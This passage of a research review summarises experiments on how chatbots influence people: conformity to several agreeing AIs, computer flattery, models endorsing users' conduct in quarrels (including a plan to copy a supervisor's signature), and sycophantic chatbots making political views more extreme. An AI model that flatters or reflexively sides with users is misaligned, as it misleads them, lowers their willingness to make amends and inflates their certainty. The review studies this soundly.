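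People who faced three chatbots that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' position on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from its position. Five chatbots did not shift opinions reliably more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted because five opponents felt too pushy, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

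For agreement, they measured attitude extremity. The table gives the average rise in extremity and participants' written answers to open questions.

| | One chatbot | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in extremity after chatbots agreed (points) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Found agreeing chatbots' arguments convincing | 58% | 54% | 50% |
| Found opposing chatbots' arguments convincing | 32% | 27% | 36% |
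| Reported some change of opinion after chatbots disagreed | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |

Five agreeing chatbots made people more extreme than three did, but neither group's effect differed reliably from that of one chatbot. The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that several agreeing chatbots polarise people more than one does. With one chatbot, the average rise in extremity was 0.25 points, more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the experiment had no control condition without a chat, and the chatbot supplied arguments as well as agreement, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from agreement.

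The added chatbots seem to have worked through normative influence. More participants felt pressure as the number of chatbots grew, but they did not find the arguments more convincing. Ratings of normative influence on a seven-point scale were also higher with five chatbots than with one, while ratings of informational influence did not differ. One participant compared the experience to being left out of a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI." Song and colleagues think people saw the chatbots as parts of one system and so took their agreement as repetition, not proof.

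Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the pressure. A host chatbot ran the discussion and pointed out that the others agreed, and two participants said this was when they felt like outsiders. The group with five chatbots was also about seven years younger on average than the other two groups, and its younger participants tended to report more normative influence.

### Advice on questions with a right answer

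Nobody can check an opinion about self-driving cars, so people had little reason to treat the chatbots' agreement as evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba tested questions that have correct answers. In their first study, 260 people recruited online in Japan each made 50 predictions about one of three things: whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet the partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple prediction program that was right in exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of the program's reasoning.

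People averaged 64% correct before any advice. On the income task, those advised by one AI finished at about 71% and those advised by three at about 74%. On the dating task, the median was 64% with one AI and 68% with three. Three AIs did not reliably improve accuracy more than one on the reoffending task, and five did not reliably improve it more than one on any task.

The number of AIs had little effect on how often people gave up their own answer, but whether the AIs agreed with each other had a large effect. The table shows how often people switched when their first answer differed from the AIs' advice, or from the majority's advice when the AIs disagreed.

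| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Here a single AI changed between a third and a half of the answers it contradicted, far more than Asch's lone opponent did. Three unanimous AIs changed 1.5 to 1.7 times as many answers as one, whereas going from one opponent to three in Asch's line test multiplied errors by about nine. The Ohio newspaper questionnaire is a much closer match, because its formula, I = 24N^0.38, implies that three people have 3^0.38, or about 1.5, times the influence of one. When people cannot check the answer themselves, the first machine seems to have most of the effect, as the first person does.

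Even that comparison may overstate what the extra AIs add, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the AIs agreed. The AIs had learned from the same data and probably agreed most often on clear cases, where someone with a different answer had good reason to reconsider.

Following a unanimous panel usually helped people, but it hurt them when the panel was wrong. On income, people whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs disagreed with them, compared with 60% when one of the three agreed. With five AIs, a lone dissenter also reduced switching on reoffending and dating, much as a dissenter in Asch's group reduced errors, but the drop on income was too small to be reliable.

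The influence looks mainly informational. Participants rated the pressure they felt between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and one wrote that when the AIs kept giving a different view, the majority seemed more correct. Some others wrote that they felt they had to go along. In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone, which should have increased normative influence, but people switched no more often than in the first study.

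These results differ from those of Song and colleagues partly because the questions differed. A consensus might indicate who is right about someone's income, but it has no obvious bearing on who is right about violent video games. The AIs also differed from each other in one experiment, whereas they presented a shared script in the other. A user who asks several chatbots for a fact may reasonably give weight to their agreement. If she asks whether she behaved well, their agreement could pressure her without telling her much.

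### Watching an AI give way

Social proof usually comes from people in the same position as the person deciding, such as fellow hotel guests. Sasaki and Inaba tried to create such a peer artificially. They had 480 people in Japan talk with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to eat more healthily. Of these, 120 talked only with that chatbot. The others were joined by a second chatbot, Yuu, which began by raising doubts. In two of the three groups with Yuu, it came to agree in the third of five turns, and in the other group it never did. Yuu chatted beforehand with some participants about their habits, including everyone in the group where it never agreed.

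Attitudes changed most when people had chatted with Yuu and then saw it persuaded. The change was 0.63 points larger, on a five-point scale, than when Yuu stayed doubtful after the same kind of chat. The reported differences imply that, compared with having no companion, a persuaded Yuu increased attitude change by about 0.27 points when a chat came first and reduced it by about 0.16 when there was no chat, but neither effect is statistically reliable. Despite the paper's title, the clearest difference from an ordinary one-to-one conversation came from the doubtful Yuu, which reduced attitude change by 0.36 points.

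Participants also recalled accepting the argument more from the third turn onwards if Yuu accepted it then. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants gave them after the conversation and the experimenters had trained them beforehand to judge whether an AI had accepted an argument. Many probably guessed the experiment's purpose.

Yuu is a program and doesn't eat, so its change of mind was poor evidence that the advice was practical. The preliminary chat increased attitude change without making the persuader seem more persuasive, which suggests that familiarity or liking contributed to the effect. In Kelman's terms, this would be identification.

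Users who had the doubtful Yuu as a fellow sceptic held out better, roughly as Asch's students did when they had a partner. The advice they resisted came from a single chatbot and was sensible advice about food, so Yuu helped them resist something that might have been good for them.

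## Flattery and endorsement from a single machine

The fourth prediction is that people like and trust a source more when it praises them, even if the praise is unearned. Testing this requires only one flatterer, and in the 1990s two Stanford researchers used a computer.

### A computer that praised at random

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. Miura and Nittono later reused the game and describe it in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions before guessing it. After a wrong guess, the player typed in a new question to help the computer do better. The computer then either praised the question or gave a generic response.

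Fogg and Nass told some of the players who received praise that it reflected the quality of their questions. They told the others that it had no basis, so those players knew the computer would have praised anything they typed. Fogg and Nass called the praise "sincere" in the first case and "flattery" in the second.

Compared with players who got generic feedback, flattered players ended in a better mood, thought they had done better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Players who believed the praise was sincere gave similar answers to the flattered players. But with only about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere and empty praise.

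Later experiments found weaker effects. Miura and Nittono summarise one by Lee (2008), in which flattery made a computer seem more likeable and trustworthy but did not make people accept its suggestions more often. Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004) repeated the animal game and found that flattery improved experienced computer users' mood and raised their opinion of the computer's performance, but did not make them like it more. Johnson and Gardner (2005) report in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* that inexperienced users did not react this way. Most people they had informally surveyed expected the opposite, reasoning that experienced users would see a computer as a mere tool.

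Miura and Nittono ran two experiments with students in Japan and added a computer that criticised them. In the first, 72 students answered 25 trivia questions, and on seven of them the computer suggested that their answer was wrong. Students it had flattered changed their answer 1.2 times on average, compared with 1.3 for those it had criticised and 2.1 for those who received no comments. These differences could be due to chance, and they provide no evidence that flattery made the computer more persuasive. Some flattered students found the messages hard to believe or irritating, and Miura and Nittono suspect that these students took the praise as sarcasm.

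The second experiment used the animal game with simpler messages, and the students knew that the feedback was random. Afterwards the computer asked how many more animals they would be willing to describe for its database. The table gives the averages for the 50 students in the analysis.

| Computer's comments | Liking for the computer (1–7) | Calmness (3–12) | Extra animals offered |
|---|---|---|---|
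| Mostly praise | 4.61 | 8.59 | 4.65 |
| Mostly criticism | 3.69 | 7.31 | 5.38 |
| None | 4.58 | 7.25 | 3.55 |

Praise made students calmer, but they liked the computer no more than students who received no comments did. Students liked the praising computer almost a full point more than the criticising one, and nearly all of that difference arose because criticism reduced liking. Without the no-comment group, the experiment would have seemed to confirm that flattery makes people like a computer more.

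Criticism also has advantages. *Criticism or Praise?* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004) describes an experiment in which people who received criticism from a computer as text reported more motivation, rated their own ability higher and remembered more. They also saw the computer as more intelligent.

### Flattery between people

Research on human flatterers also finds a stronger effect on liking than on judgment. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled studies of ingratiation, which means trying to get someone to like you, for example through compliments or agreement. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked him. The effects depended partly on how transparent the attempt was and whether the person judging was its target or an observer.

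Transparent flattery can still work, sometimes after a delay. In experiments at the Hong Kong university HKUST, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed people a department store's leaflet praising the reader's sense of fashion (HKUST, 2010). The store obviously wanted to sell clothes and knew nothing about the reader. People who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the store more favourably than those who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta concluded that flattery produces an immediate favourable reaction, which people then correct when they think about the motive. The first reaction survives the correction, so a person can hold both attitudes at once.

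In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet had not flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta attribute the difference to people no longer having the correction in mind but keeping the warm feeling. Bad news about the store, such as high prices, lowered people's considered opinion of it but not their automatic one. Flattery had less effect on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities, perhaps because they needed a compliment less.

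If chatbot users react the same way, questionnaires they fill in right after a chat may understate how much flattery affects them. Someone who dismisses a chatbot's compliments today may still be more inclined to use it next week. A chatbot's motive is also less obvious than a shop's, so users have less reason to correct their first reaction.

### Do people treat computers as people?

Fogg and Nass's experiment belonged to a research programme called Computers Are Social Actors. Its central claim is that people automatically apply to computers the social rules they use with each other, even though they know that a computer has no feelings. The usual method, as Johnson and Gardner describe it, was to take a finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer and rerun the experiment. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, for example, Fogg and Nass (1997)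 found that users gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass attributed such results to evolution. For most of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so human brains have no separate way of responding to a machine that does. On this account, neither experience nor a few decades should weaken the effect.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested the theory by repeating a 1994 experiment on politeness toward computers. A computer taught participants 20 facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. People are more polite about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion directly, and in 1994 they seemed to do the same with computers. The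 average rating that year was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, with about ten people in each group. In Heyselaar's experiment, with 132 people, the average was 5.7 on both.

Heyselaar concludes that people treat technology socially only while it is new. She also mentions that participants may instead have been polite on both machines because they now assume computers share data. Novelty also poorly explains the earlier flattery results, because the experienced users were the ones who responded to flattery in 2004.

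Her experiment weakens the theory that Fogg and Nass used to explain the results from the animal game, but it does not overturn those results, because it tested politeness and not flattery. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. However, *One size fits all?* reports that people behaved less considerately towards robots than they do towards other people.

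Flattery from a chatbot could work even if the theory is wrong. The computer in the 1997 study could not understand the questions it praised, and the flattered players knew this, but today's chatbots can often tell a good essay from a bad one. A user who feels proud when a chatbot praises her essay may be treating the praise as information about the essay, without treating the chatbot as a person.

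### Agreement that looks insincere

Combining agreement with praise can backfire. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, all based on GPT-4o. Each chatbot began with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two then adopted that opinion and argued for it, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one was warm and full of compliments, and the other was neutral and professional.

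Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and a neutral one seem more authentic. Because people who found a chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more, Sun and Wang infer that agreement lowers trust when it comes with compliments and raises it when it does not. They did not report that the agreeing, complimentary chatbot received lower trust ratings overall. Other results suggest that agreement and compliments could also raise trust. Agreeing chatbots provoked less irritation and resistance (2.09 against 2.75), and complimentary ones gave people a greater sense of human contact, which was associated with greater trust.

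The evidence for the pattern is also fairly weak. Judging by the reported standard errors, neither row of the table shows a reliable difference by itself, and only the contrast between the rows is reliable. Participants hardly noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81.

Participants' written comments help explain the ratings. Of those who talked to the agreeing, complimentary chatbot, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a human "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A man who talked to the agreeing, neutral one thought it agreed because "I was making good points about the future of driverless cars", although the researchers had programmed it to agree with everyone.

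This suggests that the most influential kind of sycophancy may not look like flattery. The experiment's attitude data weakly support this. Among people who began with a positive or negative view of self-driving cars, 73% of those who talked to the agreeing, neutral chatbot kept or strengthened that view, compared with 68% for the agreeing, complimentary one and 57–60% for the balanced ones. But these percentages include people whose views did not change, and the average change was slightly larger with the balanced chatbots (0.45 points) than with the agreeing ones (0.34 and 0.40).

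### How often chatbots take the user's side

People who ask for advice about a quarrel usually want to know whether they were right, not just to be complimented. Stanford University (2026) reports that Myra Cheng, a doctoral student there, began studying this kind of advice from AI after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts. The resulting paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. It measures how often chatbots endorse what users have done and how that endorsement affects users.

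Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral three kinds of message. A language model sorted the answers into those that explicitly endorsed the user's action, those that explicitly did not, and those that did neither. The endorsement rate is

endorsement rate = endorsing answers / (endorsing answers + non-endorsing answers)

The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which could mean a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher. The models therefore endorsed the action about 58% of the time if the increase is relative, or about 87% of the time if it is in percentage points.

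The paper does not say whether its figures are percentage increases or percentage points, but they make sense only as percentage points. The charts for ordinary advice and Reddit posts both label each model with its difference from the human rate. For the Reddit posts that rate is 0%, from which no percentage increase is possible. The average differences for the three kinds of message are 48, 51 and 47, which average to 49. So on ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action a little more than twice as often as the human advisers did.

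| Kind of message | Number | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts by people whom the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | none given | 47% |

Only in the first row could the human rate have come out differently. The human rate in the second row is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, on which the community had ruled against the poster. The models absolved about half of these posters, as a coin toss would have. That is poor judgment, but measuring how far the models lean towards users would also require posts on which the community sided with the poster. The third row is alarming for a different reason, since it includes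 a user who proposed copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work, and endorsing such a plan is wrong however often people would endorse it.

The rates also leave out answers that took no clear side. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to advice questions (29%) took a clear side, and only 22% of the answers about harmful actions did. A user with an ordinary question was therefore more likely to get an answer that neither endorsed nor rejected her action than one that endorsed it. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, reports that the results held when the researchers also counted implicit endorsement.

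Cheng and colleagues explain in that earlier version that the human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. These advisers were not the user's friends, and strangers who compete for votes may be blunter than a friend. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these models were gentler than public advice-givers, but weaker evidence that they were gentler than the people users would otherwise have asked. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and others that were tested, so current rates may differ.

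### Two imagined conflicts and a real one

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. The community had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's action, then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. They also rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

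The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The second used only the neutral replies, but some participants were told that a person had written them.

In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had adjusted the chatbot either to endorse the participant's behaviour about as often as commercial models do, or to disapprove of it. They steered participants towards ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly to spare them distress and partly because people's views of such conflicts are easier to change.

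The table shows how the approving reply or chatbot changed ratings compared with the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, label varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
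| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are statistically reliable. Participants in the approving condition were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person (50%, compared with 75% in the disapproving condition). The effects held after the researchers controlled for age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI, so they are not confined to an unusually gullible group.

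The effects were smallest in the live chat, even though it lasted eight turns and the imagined conflicts involved only one reply. One likely reason is that people in the live chat discussed their own quarrels, which they had already thought about and knew far more about than the chatbot did. Someone reading about an imaginary quarrel has little to go on except the description and the advice. The 0.49-point drop in willingness to repair in the live chat is therefore a better guide to ordinary use than the drops of more than a point in the imagined conflicts.

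The percentage changes that Cheng and colleagues report imply rough averages for the live chat. Willingness to repair averaged about 4.4 after the approving chatbot and 4.9 after the disapproving one. Both are above the middle of the scale, so even people the chatbot had supported leaned towards making amends. Feeling in the right averaged about 5.2 after the approving chatbot and 4.2 after the disapproving one, so even after eight turns with a chatbot that disapproved of their behaviour, people on average still felt slightly in the right.

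A warm, human-like style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. But approval raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm. This fits Sun and Wang's finding about agreement and compliments, although the true difference could be close to zero. If both results are right, making a chatbot sound less friendly would not make its approval less influential, and could make the chatbot more trusted.

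### The same words from a person or a machine

The experiment with labels helps separate the influence of advice from that of its apparent source. An AI wrote all the replies, and the wording did not change with the label. Participants who believed a person had written the replies rated their quality 0.64 points higher and were 0.67 points more inclined to return. They also rated the adviser's ability 0.56 points more trustworthy and its integrity 1.09 points more trustworthy.

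Telling participants that the advice came from AI had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. They thought less of the adviser when they believed it was a machine, but its approval or disapproval influenced them about as much. Cheng and colleagues conclude that telling people that advice comes from AI won't protect them from sycophancy. Tests of AI labels on chatbots that debunk false beliefs are also relevant.

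The experiment did not detect a difference in how strongly the two labels worked, but the paper's other margins of error suggest that it could have missed one of up to about half a point. That is only a third of the 1.55-point effect of approval, so most of the influence must remain under the AI label. The replies were also written in a machine-like style, and some participants may have doubted that a person wrote them.

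This supports the prediction that when influence is informational, content matters more than its source. People should care more about a human stranger's approval than a program's, so normative influence should have been stronger when the adviser was labeled human. But the participants were judging an imaginary quarrel for an adviser they would never meet, so they had little reason to seek anyone's approval. Outside that setting, a friend's approval might well count for more than a chatbot's.

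Approval had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. For each step up in perceived objectivity, approval raised the feeling of being in the right by an additional 0.72 points and lowered willingness to repair by a further 0.52. This looks like what Kelman called internalization, and Deutsch and Gerard's trusted measuring instrument would work in the same way.

However, the researchers only asked people how objective the adviser seemed and did not randomly assign them to see it as objective. People could have judged it objective because its reply had already convinced them. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that the adviser agrees with almost everyone. If perceived objectivity matters, its approval should then be much less persuasive to them.

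Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models only repeated the participants' own views. This may be because people assume that machines have no stake in human quarrels. Even without a stake, a chatbot can be biased towards the user, who is the only one telling it what happened.

### Approval compared with disapproval

All three experiments lack a no-chat control, the weakness Conlon and Schwardmann pointed out. The researchers had also instructed the comparison chatbot to criticise the user politely, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, so the one-point difference in the live chat may come partly or wholly from the criticism.

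Miura and Nittono's second experiment shows why comparing approval only with criticism can mislead. Students liked the praising computer much more than the criticising one, but comparison with students who received no comments showed that criticism had caused the difference. The same could be true of trust in a chatbot. People who were more willing to return to the approving chatbot may have been avoiding criticism, and might have rated a neutral one just as highly.

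The averages do not show whether approval or disapproval had the larger effect. In all three experiments, people who received approval rated how right they felt at about 5.1 to 5.3 on average, while the average after disapproval ranged from 3.3 to 4.2. This might suggest that disapproval had more effect. But willingness to repair shows the opposite pattern, staying near 5 after disapproval and ranging from 3.7 to 4.4 after approval. The conflicts also differed between the imagined cases and the live chat, which could explain either pattern.

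Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral comparison and explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Someone who confesses to snapping at her sister and gets only practical tips on planning the next family dinner may well conclude that she did nothing wrong. A neutral chatbot would therefore not have been a true midpoint. A group that received no advice would have avoided this problem. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group in their experiments and found that ordinary chatbot advice tends to pull people away from their first leaning.

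The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Part of the effect may come from what the disapproving replies added, such as a reminder that the sister had been cooking all day. Researchers could separate this from the effect of the verdict by testing approving replies that describe the other person's view fully and disapproving replies that leave it out. If the verdict hardly mattered once both replies contained the same facts, developers could reduce the harm by having chatbots always describe the other side, without making them criticize the user.

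For some users, the right comparison is between approval and disapproval. A woman who asks a chatbot instead of a candid friend may get approval where the friend would have criticised her, and the live chat gives a fair estimate of what she loses by making that switch.

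## Political attitudes after talking to a chatbot that agrees

The quarrel experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they could not show the effect of approval alone. Experiments on political opinions come closer to showing it, because one team included a comparison group that talked with a chatbot about pets. These experiments test the fifth prediction, that agreement makes people's opinions more extreme and makes people more certain of them. That prediction is based on research into how people respond when they learn that others agree with them, and on studies of discussions among like-minded people.

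### Learning that someone agrees

*Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (Baron et al., 1996) reports four studies of how opinions change when other people confirm them. In the first, college women rated attractiveness, and their ratings became more extreme when others agreed with them and less extreme when others disagreed. In the second, dental patients rated the comfort of the dental chair, and gave more extreme ratings after fellow patients or the dentist agreed with them. In the third, people felt more confident and gave more to charity when others supported their position, so the effect extended to behaviour that cost them money.

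The dentist is the most useful case for thinking about chatbots because he is one person rather than a crowd. He isn't sitting in the chair, so his agreement is rather poor evidence of how comfortable it feels, although he may have heard from many other patients.

The fourth study repeated the first but varied how long participants saw what they were rating. Agreement and contradiction changed people's confidence more after a brief look, as one would expect if people rely on others when they have little information of their own. Unexpectedly, the effect on the ratings did not depend on how long participants looked. A statistical analysis supported the idea that agreement makes people more confident, which makes their opinions more extreme. That analysis is weaker evidence than the rest because the experimenters controlled who received agreement but only measured confidence.

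### Why like-minded groups go further

Myers and Twenge, in *Social Psychology*, describe group polarization as the tendency of conversation among like-minded people to strengthen their existing attitudes. EBSCO's *Group Polarization* traces the research to James Stoner, who in 1961 studied groups considering risky choices. Psychologists first called the effect the "risky shift", but renamed it after finding that discussion made other attitudes more extreme too.

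Group polarization is surprising because people in groups often move towards the middle. The textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* contrasts it with Muzafer Sherif's 1936 experiment, in which people said aloud how far a point of light seemed to move and settled on answers near the middle. Sherif's participants did not discuss their judgments, so the chapter focuses on discussion as the source of polarization. It presents two lasting explanations, citing a 1976 review by Myers and Lamm and a 1986 meta-analysis by Isenberg.

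One explanation is that people hear new arguments for their own side. Suppose the strength of a woman's opinion equals the number of arguments she knows for it minus the number she knows against it. She knows four arguments for gun control and two against, so her score is +2. Her neighbour also knows four for and two against, but all six are different from hers. After they share their arguments, each knows eight for and four against, so both scores rise to +4, even if neither cares what the other thinks of her.

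The other explanation is social comparison. Each woman learns that her neighbour also favours gun control, wants to be at least as committed as the people around her, and moves further in that direction. On this account, learning the neighbour's position is enough to cause the shift, even if the neighbour's reasons are neither new nor good.

Ordinary group discussions cannot separate these explanations, because when most members lean the same way, both predict a shift towards the extreme. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, that instead used groups split into two camps of similar size favouring opposite sides. The camps should move further apart if people compare themselves with others, but closer together if people respond to arguments, because each camp hears reasons it had not considered. In the example above, if the neighbour knew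 four new arguments against gun control and two new ones for it, both women would end up with six on each side and a score of zero.

The opposing camps moved much closer together. The groups as a whole also polarized as usual, but that shift was small compared with the narrowing of the gap between camps. The gap narrowed less on popular topics, which fits the argument explanation if people have already heard most of the arguments on those topics.

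These results show that arguments can outweigh comparison, but not that comparison has no effect. Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that both are involved, with arguments "facilitating the shifts motivated by social comparison". *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* replies to them and defends the view that arguments alone are an adequate explanation. The dental chair ratings are hard to explain on that view, because agreement made them more extreme even though there is little to argue about in the comfort of a chair.

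A third influence may be the user's own repetition. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, proposed that people become more extreme partly by stating their own attitude repeatedly, and two studies supported the idea. Anyone who explains her politics to a chatbot for several turns is also repeating her own attitude.

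Under all three accounts, a single agreeing chatbot could make its user more extreme, but for different reasons. If arguments matter, the effect should depend on the facts the chatbot supplies. If agreement is enough, a chatbot that supplies no facts should also have this effect. If repetition is the cause, the chatbot's replies should hardly matter.

### Gun control, and a chat about pets

Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested 3,285 people in three experiments for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Hedrih describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026).

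| Experiment | Participants | Models | Chatbots compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,083 | GPT-4o | Default, sycophantic, disagreeable, and one that discussed pets |
| Second | 1,019 | GPT-5 | As in the first |
| Third | 1,183 | GPT-5, Claude and Gemini | Sycophantic and disagreeable, each with or without facts |

The first experiment was about gun control, and the second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The researchers kept the numbers of Democratic and Republican supporters roughly equal. They prompted the sycophantic chatbot to affirm the participant's view, and the disagreeable one to question it and open the participant to other perspectives. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their opinion and their certainty before and after the conversation.

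For political attitudes, the pet conversation works much like a no-chat control, because nobody in that group heard anything about gun control. People in the group still talked to an AI and answered the same questions twice, as the other participants did. If people tend to give more moderate answers the second time, the control group will too.

Iyer reports, apparently from the first experiment, that the sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who started at 80 would end at about 83 after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and about 78 after talking to the disagreeable one. These shifts are small, but they came from one short conversation about an issue that Americans have argued over for decades. Certainty rose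 more than extremity, as would be expected if people grow more confident before they grow more extreme, but the two scales may not be comparable.

The gap in extremity between the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots was 4.96 points, and the sycophantic one accounted for only 54% of it. So disagreement did make people more moderate, at least in the experiment where a figure comparing it with the control group is available. Rathje and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the three experiments together, and report that disagreeable chatbots also reduced certainty. The third experiment provides less direct evidence because its main comparisons were between disagreeable and sycophantic chatbots.

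Participants who talked to the agreeing chatbot may have become more extreme partly because they stated their own views. The control group wrote about pets, so it didn't get the same practice at defending an opinion on gun control. But people who talked to the disagreeable chatbot also discussed gun control, and they became less extreme, so stating one's views can't have been the main influence on everyone.

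### The default chatbot

Rathje and colleagues expected the default GPT-4o to make people more extreme as well, but they found no statistically significant increase. With about 270 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a rise half as large as the sycophantic chatbot's, so the true effect may not be zero. Still, the experiment provides no good evidence that an ordinary conversation with GPT-4o about gun control made anyone's views more extreme.

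This contrasts with the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose tested models often endorsed users' behaviour. Those users were asking about their own lives, though, and the models had only their accounts of what happened. On gun control, a model's training data includes many arguments from both sides, and its answer may well present some from each. In the earlier example, three new arguments on each side would leave the woman with seven for and five against, so her score would stay at +2. Three new arguments for her side alone would raise it to +5.

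A default chatbot does not always give a balanced selection, because the user influences what it selects. Someone who asks for the best reasons to support gun control will get them, even if the company did not train the model to flatter users. The finding about GPT-4o applies to the conversations that participants had, and people preparing for a speech or an argument with a relative may ask for something quite different.

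### Facts or validation

The sycophantic chatbots in the first two experiments could both approve of the user and supply evidence for her side, so either the approval or the evidence could have caused the change. The third experiment separated the two by using one sycophantic chatbot that supported the participant's opinion with facts and another that validated it without facts. The disagreeable chatbots also came in versions with and without facts.

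When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the one-sided presentation of facts drove the changes in both extremity and certainty. Validation instead explained how much people enjoyed the conversation.

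This favours the argument explanation of group polarization. A chatbot that only says it agrees gives the user approval and a position to compare with her own, but neither seems to have moved her opinion much. A chatbot that gives her three statistics also gives her new arguments. The statistics can all be true and still strengthen her view if the chatbot leaves out those that don't support it. According to the Bayesian account in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), such selection can make even a careful reasoner more confident.

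The result is less decisive than it appears, because finding a reliable gap in one pair of groups but not in another does not prove that the gaps differ. Suppose, hypothetically, that the gap was 4 points with facts and 2 points without, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the first gap would be statistically reliable, but the difference between them would be 2 points with a standard error of about 2.1, which could easily be chance. The real gap without facts may have been zero. The best test is to compare the two gaps directly. A comparison with people who discussed pets would also show whether validation alone changes opinions at all.

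Baron and colleagues, in contrast, found that agreement did make ratings more extreme. Their participants were judging things they had just encountered and had few reasons of their own. A person who has held a view on abortion for 20 years already knows that many people share it, so hearing one more person agree gives her little new information, whereas a particular statistic may be new to her. If this explains the difference, validation without facts could still matter when the user is forming a first impression, such as whether a new colleague was rude to her, but studies of political topics would be unlikely to detect the effect.

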